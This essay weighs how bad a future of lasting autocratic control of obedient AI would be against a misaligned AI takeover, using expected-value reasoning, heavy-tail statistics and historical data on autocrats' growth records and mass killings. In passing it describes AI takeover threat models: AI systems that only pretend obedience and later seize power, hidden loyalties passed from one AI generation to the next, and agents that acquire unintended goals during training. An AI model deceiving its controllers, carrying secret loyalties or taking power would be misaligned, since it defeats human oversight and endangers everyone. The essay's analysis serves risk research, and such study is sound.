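# Autocratic Control of AI Compared with Misaligned AI: Why the Worst Regimes May Matter More than the Typical One

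## The two outcomes being compared

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about two ways humanity could permanently lose control of its future. A dictator or small ruling group could use AI systems more capable than any human expert to hold power forever. Or the AI systems could take power themselves, pursuing goals that nobody meant to give them. Several writers have asked which would be worse, and the answer depends a great deal on the kind of dictator.

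Both outcomes would require very capable AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a long study by the research group Forethought, examines how a few people could use AI to seize a state. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can also run robots in place of soldiers and labourers. Forethought acknowledged wide disagreement about whether and when such systems will exist, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought five or ten years plausible. The number of systems matters as well as their skill. Forethought estimated that if an AI system could think as efficiently as a human brain, a company could by 2030 afford to run millions or billions of copies day and night.

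### Obedient AI and misaligned AI

An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections, such as China, where one party has governed since 1949. A totalitarian regime is an autocracy whose rulers also impose an ideology and try to control nearly all of private life, as Stalin did in the Soviet Union. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* follows the political scientist Juan Linz in placing regimes on a spectrum from liberal democracies to totalitarian states, with a broad authoritarian middle where rulers tolerate some private independence.

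Obedient AI is AI that reliably does what its controllers want, whatever they want. Much technical safety research aims at roughly this, and it would be good news if the controllers were decent. But in the essay's words, "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia." The autocratic outcome is one in which a regime or a single ruler has lasting control of obedient AI. That control need not be global to matter. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a totalitarian group that captured one great power and kept it could still control a significant share of humanity's future, partly through its influence on matters such as how countries govern space.

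In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity. This can happen without anyone designing the systems to be malicious. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, describes how developers may train AI agents mostly on tasks that software scores automatically, such as programming exercises. The agents could then develop a desire to solve tricky problems, or an aversion to running behind schedule, with much less concern for people. Once in power, such systems might use the future for something nearly worthless from a human point of view, although Davidson expects that some training in kindness would have a lasting effect.

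One outcome can turn into the other. A would-be dictator may believe that his AI is obedient when it is only pretending, and Forethought's researchers warn that a coup with such systems might succeed for a while, until the systems seized power for themselves. That case counts as a misaligned takeover because the AI ends up in control. A dictatorship that falls after twenty years counts as neither outcome.

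The comparison assumes that one of the two outcomes has happened and is about how good or bad the future would then be. How likely each outcome is remains a separate question. In a calculation it calls highly simplified, 80,000 Hours put the chance of lasting totalitarian rule below 1%. That figure excludes milder autocracies.

### Three routes to autocratic control

The most familiar route is victory by an existing autocracy. A state with much better AI than its rivals could conquer them, or merely threaten them until they gave way. 80,000 Hours offers the Gulf War as a small precedent, since American superiority in precision-guided weapons and computing proved overwhelming. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classes about half of the world's countries as autocracies, but far fewer could gain such a lead in AI. Forethought placed the United States at the frontier in 2025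 and mentioned only China as a possible successor.

A small group could also seize power inside a democracy. Established democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup, which Forethought attributes to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting their comrades to be loyal too. An army of machines that obey one person would remove that safeguard. Forethought's researchers imagine a government that buys and deploys AI-controlled robots during an international crisis. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but have no clear guidance for when the two conflict. In some such cases, they would carry out an illegal order.

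AI systems could also be secretly loyal. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. Each generation would do the same to the next, until their descendants were running a country's weapons. Or a few people might have far better AI than everyone else and use it to hack military robots or plan a conventional coup. Past plotters have succeeded with only a few battalions when they could stop the rest of the army from intervening. In 2025 Forethought's researchers judged that deception by AI systems was still basic and easy to discover, so this part of their case depends on progress they expected but had not yet seen. If they are right, a coup in the country with the leading AI could end in control of the rest of the world.

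A milder regime can also become harsher over time. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that an authoritarian ruler who wants totalitarian control only has to strengthen machinery that already exists, while a would-be totalitarian in a democracy must first dismantle checks and balances and overcome the public's expectation of personal liberty. Most authoritarian rulers have never taken that step, but all of them needed generals and ministers. Forethought's researchers worry that a leader could come to power with human allies and later replace even the closest of them with AI, leaving nobody whose objections matter. An international body could also become harsher. 80,000 Hours reports the economist Bryan Caplan's worry that fear of pandemics, climate change or AI could push governments into widespread surveillance, which a totalitarian group might later take over. A regime's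 character when it takes power is therefore an uncertain guide to its character a century later.

### What a ruler would no longer need

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought counts people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders among the crucial checks on power throughout history. Obedient AI would let a ruler do without all three groups. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and AI systems could do the work of civil servants, including the surveillance, censorship and propaganda that some of them might object to. Once machines did the workers' jobs, strikes would lose their force, and the ruler would lose one selfish reason to keep the population fed and healthy.

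Rulers also die, despite attempts to extend their lives. Chinese emperors drank supposed elixirs of immortality, some of which probably contained lead, and Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, took blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in state money on life extension research, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) pointed out that internal killing in the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin died, and that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. He then asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or only by luck. If they were short-lived by nature, he thought, they probably do not belong among the global catastrophic risks.

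AI could weaken the natural limits on how long a totalitarian regime lasts. 80,000 Hours traces the fall of past totalitarian regimes to foreign enemies, domestic resistance and succession problems, and describes how AI could deal with all three. A decisive military lead would protect the regime from foreign enemies, and surveillance and lie detection could catch resisters before they organised. A dictator could avoid the succession problem by instructing an AI system to keep pursuing his goals after his death and giving it control of the army and the police. Digital error correction (the techniques that keep copied data free of mistakes) could stop those goals from drifting.

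The result would be lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer change a regime or its values. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that far better forecasting would make those in power much less likely to lose it through a blunder. It also argues that if people settle other star systems, and those systems prove much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds them at the start could keep them indefinitely. These arguments depend on many assumptions. 80,000 Hours itself notes that no state has come close to such dominance, that other countries would fight it, and that new technology could also help people share information and resist. But the argument does show that the short lives of past dictatorships are less reassuring than they seem, because AI could plausibly remove the things that cut them short.

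### Averages, spreads and the question

Comparing futures that might turn out in many different ways requires four more terms. The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $4 on tails has an expected value of $3. Variance measures how widely the outcomes spread around the expected value, and is the average of their squared distances from it. A toss that pays $103 on heads and costs $97 on tails also has an expected value of $3, but its variance is much larger.

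The two sets of scores below are invented for illustration. Each gives the value of the future under five equally likely kinds of regime, with higher numbers for better futures.

| | Scores | Average | Middle score | Worst score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow spread | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Wide spread | −15, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5 | 10 | −15 | 100 |

The two sets have the same average. In the narrow set, any regime picked at random gives a fair idea of the whole. In the wide set, four of the five regimes score 10, twice the average, so a random pick would probably miss the one bad score that pulls the average down. Variance alone doesn't show whether the rare surprises are good or bad. The scores 25, 0, 0, 0, 0 also have an average of 5 and a variance of 100, but their rare surprise is a good one. With autocracies, the worry is about rare bad surprises.

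A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme cases are common enough that a few of them make up much of the total. Mass killing is an example. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 episodes since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each, and the ten worst account for 68% of those deaths. An extreme-suffering outcome, or s-risk, is a future with far more suffering than anything in history, and it would lie at the far end of such a tail. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that an oppressive state could use AI systems that can suffer and give them no protection.

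The comparison with a misaligned takeover could use a typical autocracy, the probability-weighted average of autocracies, or the worst plausible regimes. In the wide set, these choices give 10, 5 and −15. A typical autocracy is the easiest to picture and has the most evidence behind it. The weighted average covers every regime but depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Focusing on the worst regimes guards against disaster but lets an unlikely case decide the comparison. Misaligned takeovers also vary in how bad they are, so the same choice arises for them.

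People have discussed this question for some time. At Forethought, Davidson said he leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering, had often discussed the comparison. The reader also recalled that writers on LessWrong, an online forum with a long interest in AI risk, had concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. These are one person's recollections. The reader also pointed out that people were taking "might be worse" in the title to mean "will be worse in expectation". The title's wording concerns a plausible bad case, whereas an expectation averages over all cases, weighted by their probability.

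Governments and AI companies have to act on some view of which outcome is worse, even if they never state it. A government that has the worst regimes in mind has a reason to race a rival autocracy to advanced AI, even if that means less safety, while one that has a mild autocracy in mind has a reason to go more slowly. Developers face a similar choice about how readily a military AI system should refuse orders. Forethought's researchers would like such systems to judge for themselves whether an order is legal, because that makes them harder to use in a coup. But the same independence would make the systems more dangerous if their developers had failed to give them the right values.

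## Why a typical autocracy cannot stand for all autocracies

### The case for picturing an ordinary regime

Most people who live under dictators today lead fairly ordinary lives, and that is the best reason to judge autocracy by its typical case. Garfinkel made this point even though he was not optimistic about politics. In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), he noted that states have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only the last two hundred or so. He worried that automation would remove the reasons elites have had to share power. He estimated a roughly 80% chance that, if people still exist and govern themselves in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of them will live in proper democracies than today, though he later said he hadn't thought the figure through very rigorously.

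In the discussion of the essay, Garfinkel called this bad news for future people. Massacres and famines have been much more common under dictatorships than under democracies, and he expected the average dictator to have worse values than the average person. But he was not sure people should imagine a dystopia. He wrote that most people already live under dictatorial governments, and that for most of them daily life "doesn't feel like a boot on the face." The average person in Hanoi does not think they are living through a catastrophe. He also thought that growing prosperity could keep improving people's lives even while their politics got worse.

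More recent figures support his premise. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues 2026), counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The autocracies held 74% of the world's population, about 6 billion people, but closed autocracies, V-Dem's most restrictive category, held only 28%. If life under every autocracy were a disaster, most people would be living through one now.

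*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same approach to a future in which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) rules with advanced AI. The post points out that a government nobody could overthrow would have less need to police what people say, and that AI might let central planners avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign. It also acknowledges that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure. It tentatively concludes that the average person would live fairly well, but that the future would miss most of its possible value because a few rulers would hold nearly all the power and moral progress would slow down.

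A reader raised a similar worry with Garfinkel, arguing that if the whole world permanently became like present-day Hanoi, this could plausibly count as an existential catastrophe, even though Hanoi isn't awful by today's standards. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and a decent but permanently limited world might fit that definition.

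Using invented numbers, we can value the best possible future at +100 and extinction, or a future with nobody in it, at 0. A typical autocratic future gets +30, meaning that most people's lives are worth living but the world falls far short of what it could have been. If a misaligned AI takeover would leave an empty future, the typical autocracy is 30 points better, and the comparison looks easy.

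### Adding up the kinds of regime

The trouble is that nobody gets to choose the typical autocracy. Someone who supposes that some autocracy will prevail, without knowing which, faces a list of possible regimes, each with its own probability and its own value. If the regime weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, and the values are v₁, v₂ and so on, the expected value of autocratic control is

E = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

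The weights add up to 1, because they suppose that some autocracy has already won.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are three kinds of regime. A mild one has a weight of 25% and a value of +50, a typical one has 70% and +30, and a totalitarian one has 5% and −600. The expected value is 12.5 + 21 − 30, or 3.5. The typical-regime estimate is 30, more than eight times as high, even though 95% of the weight lies on regimes worth 30 or more. The −600 is only illustrative, since it is debatable whether any future could be six times as bad as the best one is good.

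Someone who looks only at the typical case won't notice if the worst case gets worse. If the totalitarian future were worth −6,000, the expected value would fall to −266.5, but the typical regime would still be worth +30. Similarly, a statement about how most people live under most regimes can be true even if the remaining cases are bad enough to outweigh all the others.

The existence of other countries also limits the harm that the worst regimes do today. When one government out of 92 turns murderous, the other 91 continue as before, and some people can escape across a border. Neighbours can intervene, as Vietnam did when it invaded Cambodia and drove out Pol Pot. Under an autocracy with lasting control of obedient AI, there might be no neighbours to intervene and no better-run country to flee to.

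Even a single named regime should count as several entries on the list, because it can change so much over time. A commenter on *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* called its picture of the future "oddly static", because the outlook of China's leaders had changed massively several times in a century. The same party that ran the Great Leap Forward now governs China's fairly comfortable cities. The calculation therefore has to distinguish between a regime's possible histories, including who leads it when its rule becomes permanent.

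Leadership changes before lock-in can greatly increase the weight on the worst cases. Suppose that a regime changes leaders ten times before lock-in, that each new leader has a 1% chance of being terrible, and that any terrible leader would use AI to make his own rule permanent. The chance that a terrible leader locks in his rule is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. The chance would be lower under other assumptions, for example if the party could remove a terrible leader in time. Assessing the regime only as it is today would leave out this risk.

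### Choosing the weights

A sum over every kind of regime can still be wrong if its weights are wrong. The simplest method is to give each past autocracy equal weight. This would make sense if each were equally likely to control advanced AI, but a small island dictatorship seems less likely to do so than a superpower.

V-Dem's figures show how much the weights matter. Nord and colleagues score each country's liberal democracy from 0 to 1 and average the scores in four ways. When every country counts equally, the average has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak of 0.41 to about 0.37, its 1995 level. When countries are weighted by population, it has fallen 30% from its 2003 peak of 0.39 to about 0.27, its 1978 level. Weighted by territory, it is back at its 1989 level. Weighted by the size of each economy, it is about 0.38, its lowest level in more than fifty years.

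All four averages use the same countries and scores, but they measure different things. The population average describes the experience of an average person, so it is the right choice for a claim like Garfinkel's about how most people live. The economic average is more relevant to who might win a contest over AI, because wealth helps a state build data centres and armies. It is only a rough stand-in, since a rich country with no AI industry would count for too much.

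The people who end up in power may also differ from the other people who could have. Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeovers considers the average human who would actually seize power, rather than the average human. People vary enormously in how kind they are, and he expected a self-obsessed person with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) to be the most likely to try. He therefore thought that some people could be far worse than average, and that seizing power could strongly select for them. A ruler who came to power by ordinary succession, or a committee that inherited a powerful state, would have been selected differently.

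The expected value depends heavily on how likely each kind of regime is to gain lasting control. Suppose that 95 of 100 past autocracies were typical and 5 were totalitarian, with values of +30 and −600 as before. If each regime counts once, the totalitarian kind has a weight of 5% and the expected value is −1.5, close to break-even. If a totalitarian regime is three times as likely as a typical one to gain lasting control, perhaps because it tries harder, its weight rises to 15/110, or nearly 14%, and the expected value falls to about −56. If it is only half as likely, perhaps because it drives away or kills its best scientists, its weight is under 3% and the expected value is about +14.

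All three versions use the same historical record. The difference between them is a judgement about how totalitarian regimes would fare in a struggle over AI. Counting regimes cannot settle that judgement, which determines whether autocracy comes out better or worse than an empty future.

### What a small sample leaves out

People also estimate the value of autocracy from the few cases they happen to know. A few cases are enough for many quantities, such as height, where the average of ten adults is usually close to the average of all adults. But they can be misleading for heavy-tailed quantities, because rare extreme cases can change the average a lot.

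*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses the 600 largest cities in the United States to illustrate how poorly an average can represent a group. Their average population in 2000 was about 166,000. If city sizes had followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same average and spread, the largest would have been about the size of Indianapolis, with 782,000 people, but New York had 8 million. The paper also imagines American heights following a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which each doubling of size divides the frequency by the same factor. With roughly the real average height, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, about 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, so the average would describe hardly anybody.

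A researcher who measured a handful of people in that country would probably report that everyone is tiny. A small sample of autocracies can mislead in the same way, even if there are only two kinds. Suppose 95% of regimes are typical, worth +30 each, and 5% are totalitarian, worth −600 each, so the expected value is −1.5. If a historian picks ten regimes at random and averages their values, the possible results are as follows.

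| Totalitarian regimes among the ten | Chance of this sample | Average of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | +30 |
| One | 32% | −33 |
| Two | 7% | −96 |
| Three or more | 1% | −159 or lower |

About 60% of the time, the historian's sample of ten includes no totalitarian regime, and the historian reports that autocracies are worth +30. Most of the other samples include one or two, and the reported value is far too low. No sample of ten has an average close to the true one of −1.5. If totalitarian regimes made up 1% of autocracies, even a sample of fifty would miss them about 60% of the time.

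Real data on violence have the same problem. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 events since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Most were wars, but the list included the violence of the bloodiest dictatorships, such as Stalin's and Mao's, against their own citizens. Casualties had such a heavy tail that the curve that best fitted the large conflicts had an infinite average. A real average cannot be infinite, since no conflict can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the numbers to account for that limit, fitted the curve, and converted the results back.

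Among conflicts with at least 145,000 casualties, scaled to today's population, they estimated in this way that the true average was about 37 million, compared with a recorded average of about 18 million. The estimated average was 1.85 to 2.88 times the recorded one, depending on the minimum size they set. To check whether poor records could explain the extremely heavy tail, they randomly deleted up to a tenth of the large conflicts in each of 100,000 trials, and the tail remained extremely heavy in more than 99% of them. They also pointed out that a single extreme war can make the recorded average jump.

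A later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), puts the estimated average at three or more times the recorded one. Neither 2.08 nor 3 is a measured fact, because the estimates have to describe wars larger than any on record and so depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The data set is also mainly about wars. It is evidence that the average of a short record tends to understate this sort of harm, but it doesn't show how large the tail is for autocracies in particular.

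Collecting more cases would help only very slowly. According to *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014), a statistical paper on estimating how much of a total comes from its largest cases, a sample of a hundred million can still count as small when the tail is heavy enough. There will never be that many autocracies, so waiting for an average to settle won't work. Anyone who wants to know about the worst regimes has to study them directly, along with the conditions that produce them, and then reason about how likely those conditions are.

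### Treating the worst regime as certain

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and judge all autocracies by the worst ones. 80,000 Hours reports that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century, and people who have read about Stalin or Mao may think of them whenever they hear the word "dictator". If they then conclude that any autocracy with obedient AI would be a nightmare, they are in effect giving the worst regime a weight of 100%.

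In the two-kind example, assuming the worst regime changes the expected value from −1.5 to −600, an error roughly twenty times as large as the error from assuming the typical regime. This makes the case for racing a rival autocracy to advanced AI look stronger, since even extinction is far better than −600. It would also lead people to treat a mild one-party state and a genocidal one as equally dangerous rivals, though a government might reasonably cooperate with the first and resist the second.

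A cruel ruler wouldn't guarantee the worst outcome either. Davidson pointed out that people with dark traits often behave badly because it gets them something. A ruler who already controls the world and has more wealth than he could ever use has less reason to mistreat anyone. This argument is plausible for greedy rulers but weaker for sadistic or vengeful ones, who might want to mistreat people for its own sake. Davidson noted that such motives seem more likely in humans than in AI systems. So even when a ruler is known to have a bad character, there is still a range of outcomes to average over.

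### Expected value is an average too

Someone could object that it is inconsistent to criticize averages and then rely on expected value, which is also an average. If the average of past regimes is misleading, the average of possible future regimes may be misleading too.

Averaging is sound if it takes the value of every regime that might win and weights it by that regime's chance of winning. A worst case with a 5% chance then counts for exactly 5% of its value. The result is misleading if the average uses the wrong quantities or the wrong weights. Someone who says "the average autocracy is tolerable" may instead mean that the middle regime on a list is tolerable, or that a person in an average country has a tolerable life.

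A less obvious mistake is to average the regimes' traits and then value the resulting average regime. Suppose each regime has a cruelty score c and its future is worth 35 − 5c², so that each extra step of cruelty does more damage than the last. Nine regimes have a cruelty of 1 and are worth +30 each, and one has a cruelty of 10 and is worth −465. A regime with the average cruelty, 1.9, would be worth about +17, but the average value of the ten regimes is −19.5.

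Picturing an "average dictator", with a bit of each real dictator in him, underestimates the average harm done by real dictators, because harm grows faster than cruelty. A slightly crueller police force might ruin a few more lives, while a government that turns from political repression to mass murder can ruin millions. If harm grew in proportion to cruelty, the average dictator would do as much harm as real dictators do on average.

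A more serious challenge to expected value comes from people who doubt that very small probabilities should count in full when the stakes are enormous. They might accept the arithmetic but dispute the decision rule, and so refuse to base a policy on a regime with a one-in-a-million chance of arising. But few people would reject the ordinary calculation for probabilities of 5% or 10%, since individuals and governments insure against much less likely disasters.

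### How likely and how bad

The whole calculation can be reduced to two unknowns. Put all the tolerable regimes together and give them the typical value of +30. Let p be the weight of the worst kind of regime and −X its value. Then the expected value of autocratic control is 30(1 − p) − pX, and it falls below that of an empty future when

X > 30(1 − p)/p

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the odds against the worst regime. If that regime has a 10% weight, the odds are 9 to 1 against, so to break even it has to be 9 times as bad as a typical regime is good, or −270. The table gives the break-even value for several weights, along with the expected value if the worst regime is exactly as bad as the best future is good.

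| Weight of the worst regime (p) | Worst regime must be worse than | Expected value if the worst regime is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −30 | −35 |
| 25% | −90 | −2.5 |
| 10% | −270 | +17 |
| 5% | −570 | +23.5 |
| 1% | −2,970 | +28.7 |

If no future can be worse than −100, the worst regime needs a weight of more than 30/130, or about 23%, to make autocracy worse than an empty future. Someone might accept this limit because the resources needed to create a very happy population could create, at most, an equally unhappy one. Others would reject it because they think the most intense suffering is stronger than the greatest happiness, or that suffering should count for more. Without a limit, even a 1% weight could be enough.

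The rows below 25% also show that the worst regime can matter even when autocracy remains better than an empty future. With a 10% weight and a value of −100, the worst regime lowers autocracy's expected value from +30 to +17. Losing almost half of this advantage might change how much risk a government should accept to avoid a misaligned takeover.

The value of +30 for a typical regime is a guess, and the break-even value for a worst regime moves in proportion to it. If a typical autocratic future were worth only +10, a worst regime with a 5% weight would need to be worse than −190 instead of −570. If no regime could be worse than −100, the worst regime's weight would need to exceed only 9% with a typical future worth +10, but 37.5% with one worth +60.

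Valuing a misaligned takeover at zero is also a simplification. If its expected value is a, autocratic control is worse when X is greater than (30(1 − p) − a)/p. A takeover by AI systems that kept some concern for people might be worth +10, in which case a 5% chance of a regime worse than −370 would make autocratic control the worse outcome in expectation. If the takeover were worth −20, the regime would have to be worse than −970. The value of a should itself be a probability-weighted sum over different kinds of takeover.

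Nobody knows p precisely, but we can still do the calculation. Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 9% should use 5%, provided that the badness of the worst regime doesn't depend on which figure is right. The break-even point is then −570. Averaging the two separate break-even points, −2,970 and about −303, would give roughly −1,640 and make the worst regime seem much less important than it is. The 9% estimate should count for more because it contributes most of the chance of disaster.

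Two people can agree about life under an ordinary autocracy and still disagree about whether autocratic control would be better than an empty future. Say both value an ordinary autocracy at +30 and an empty future at 0. If one gives the worst regime a 1% weight and a value of −100, the expected value of autocratic control is +28.7. If the other gives it a 5% weight and a value of −1,000, the expected value is −21.5. To resolve their disagreement, they would need evidence about how likely the worst regimes are to win and how much suffering such a regime could cause with advanced AI, rather than more evidence about ordinary autocracies such as Vietnam's.

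## How far autocracies have differed in growth and in killing

Differences among autocracies are easiest to see in economic growth, because most countries have had yearly income figures for decades. Mass killing is closer to the kind of harm that could make an autocratic future worse than an empty one, but its records are much rougher, and a few events dominate them.

### Growth after a ruler's death

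A new ruler often takes over because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after a change of leader can mislead. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy. Their data cover 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassination may well be a response to how the country is doing. For 57 of the others, they had enough data to compare average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after it.

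Growth varies from year to year, so the two averages would differ somewhat even if leaders made no difference. Suppose yearly growth has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of σ. Luck alone then gives the change between the two five-year averages a variance of 2σ²/5. If leaders differ in the growth they bring about, with a standard deviation of θ, and each new leader is unrelated to the last, this adds 2θ². The ratio of the actual variance to the variance from luck is then

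J = 1 + 5θ²/σ²

If leaders made no difference, J would be close to 1. Jones and Olken found a J of 1.31 for all 57 deaths. With σ at about 6 percentage points, θ is about 1.5 points of growth a year. For autocrats, J was 1.62, which makes θ about 2.1 points. For democratic leaders, they found no detectable effect. Growing 2.1 points faster each year makes a country about 50% richer after twenty years than it would otherwise have been, so it matters a great deal which autocrat a country gets. As a check, they reran the test as if each death had happened five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

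The average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero. Growth sped up in some countries and slowed down in others, as one would expect if some of the dead leaders had been better than their successors and some worse. Two of the most dramatic cases were improvements. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who set up a one-party communist state and nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died.

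Autocrats had particularly strong effects on growth where no political parties or legislatures restrained them. Leaders of the poorest countries seemed to have no effect, and Jones and Olken speculate that weak or failed states may limit what a ruler can do. A ruler with obedient AI would face neither limit, so the historical record may understate how much his character would matter.

### Two centuries of growth

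Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, looked at a much longer period, using data on 184 countries, some of it going back to 1789. He calculated each country's average yearly growth in income per person for each decade.

| Growth in income per person, % a year | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average decade | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 2.1 |
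| Worst tenth of decades, at or below | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| Worst twentieth of decades, at or below | −2.7 | −0.5 |

The variance in growth for autocracies is about 2.3 times that for democracies (3.2² divided by 2.1²). In one autocratic decade out of twenty, the economy shrank by about a quarter or more. Between 1950 and 2000, growth in the relatively autocratic countries ranged from nearly −2% a year in the Democratic Republic of Congo to nearly 6% a year in Taiwan. Over fifty years, those rates would reduce income per person by almost two thirds in the Democratic Republic of Congo and raise it eighteenfold in Taiwan. No relatively democratic country became poorer over the same period.

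Part of the gap comes from which countries are autocratic, rather than from autocracy itself. When Knutsen compared each country only with itself at other times, the link between autocracy and unstable growth weakened, and on one of his two measures of democracy it could have been due to chance. He also cites evidence that autocracies overstate their growth, which would hide some of their bad decades.

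Some of the variation depends on how a regime shares power. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, separated personalist autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, where something like a ruling party or legislature restrains the ruler. Their example of the first is Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko, and of the second, Singapore under the People's Action Party. Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. One extra point of growth a year makes a country 64% richer after fifty years than it would otherwise be.

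They then compared income before and after countries changed regime, adjusting for each country's earlier growth. They tried eight common ways of classifying regimes, and autocracy reduced growth under five of them. In those cases, the reduction was concentrated in personalist regimes, which also had less private investment, worse public services or more conflict. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

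This helps only a little in deciding which autocracies to worry about. Growth rates varied much more within both kinds of autocracy than among democracies, so institutions that work well on average don't guarantee a good result in any one case. Regimes also move between the two kinds. Blattman and colleagues point out that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, two of the world's most powerful autocrats, have been removing the institutional checks on their rule.

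### Telling good rulers from lucky ones

Identifying which leaders were good for growth is much harder than showing that leaders differ. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 had contributed to growth, using a method that education economists use to estimate how much a teacher adds to pupils' test scores. They could distinguish a leader's effect from zero for only about 45 of the 650 leaders with at least three years in office and complete data. Assuming that every leader had no effect gave more accurate estimates than using the average growth rate during each leader's time in office.

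Luck affects growth so much that a leader's own contribution is hard to measure. In the simulations, leaders' true contributions had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while luck moved each year's growth by about 5 points. Over five years, some of the luck cancels out, but it still shifts the average by about 2.2 points (5 divided by the square root of 5), which is more than the leader does. The best estimate of a leader's contribution therefore typically shrinks the difference between their record and a typical leader's by a factor of six. If an economy grew 6 points a year faster than expected under some ruler, a good guess is that the ruler was responsible for about 1 of them.

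The leader with the largest estimated positive contribution to growth was Seretse Khama, the widely admired first president of Botswana. The most clearly harmful was Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general whose coup in Haiti led other countries to impose severe sanctions. Easterly and Pennings agree that autocrats differ from one another more than democratic leaders do. But growth in autocracies is also noisier, so autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have effects that could be distinguished from the noise.

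These findings are compatible with those of Jones and Olken, who measured how much leaders differ as a group. Showing that a group varies takes far less evidence than ranking its members, just as a few hundred coin tosses can show that some coins in a bag are biased without showing which ones. For the comparison with misaligned AI, it is more useful to know how much autocrats differ than how they rank, because nobody knows which of them would win control of AI. Ten years of fast growth does not prove that a particular government could be trusted with the future.

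### A wide spread without a heavy tail

Growth under autocracy varies widely, which doesn't by itself mean it has a heavy tail, though the figures do include more extreme decades than a bell curve would predict. In a bell curve with the average and standard deviation that Knutsen found for autocracies, the worst 5% of decades would have growth of about −4.3% a year or lower. The actual cutoff is −2.7%, because most decades were fairly close to the average and a few extreme ones raised the standard deviation.

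But even an extreme decade can't move average growth very far. If one economy shrank by 30% every year for ten years, it would lower average annual growth across a thousand decades by only about 0.03 percentage points. An economy can't lose more than all of its income, which limits how much a single disaster can affect the average.

If only growth mattered, picturing a typical autocracy would be a reasonable shortcut. The estimate might be off by a percentage point or two a year, but no rare regime would be bad enough to outweigh all the others. Growth is also a less useful guide to future autocracies than to past ones, because a ruler with enough AI workers might get rich however badly he governed.

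### The ten worst atrocities

Death tolls vary widely. The essay on ideological fanaticism covers 116 mass killings since 1800, with a combined toll of 266 million, or about 2.3 million each on average. The ten worst killed 181 million people. The other 106 killed 85 million, or about 0.8 million each, so leaving out the ten worst reduces the average by about two thirds.

By the essay's count, totalitarian regimes were responsible for 153 million of the deaths (60%) and other authoritarian regimes for 76 million (30%). Democracies were responsible for less than 3%, and armed groups outside government for most of the rest. These percentages imply a total of about 255 million, slightly below the full list's 266 million, so they apparently leave out some deaths.

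Totalitarian regimes killed about twice as many people as all other autocracies combined, even though most autocracies never became totalitarian. The average totalitarian regime must therefore have killed much more than twice as many people as the average non-totalitarian autocracy. The exact ratio depends on how many regimes of each kind there have been, which is open to dispute.

### Fitting a power law

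To estimate how often events even worse than the ten worst so far might happen, researchers fit a curve, usually a power law, to the large events. Under a power law, the probability of an event with x deaths is proportional to x^−α, and a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail.

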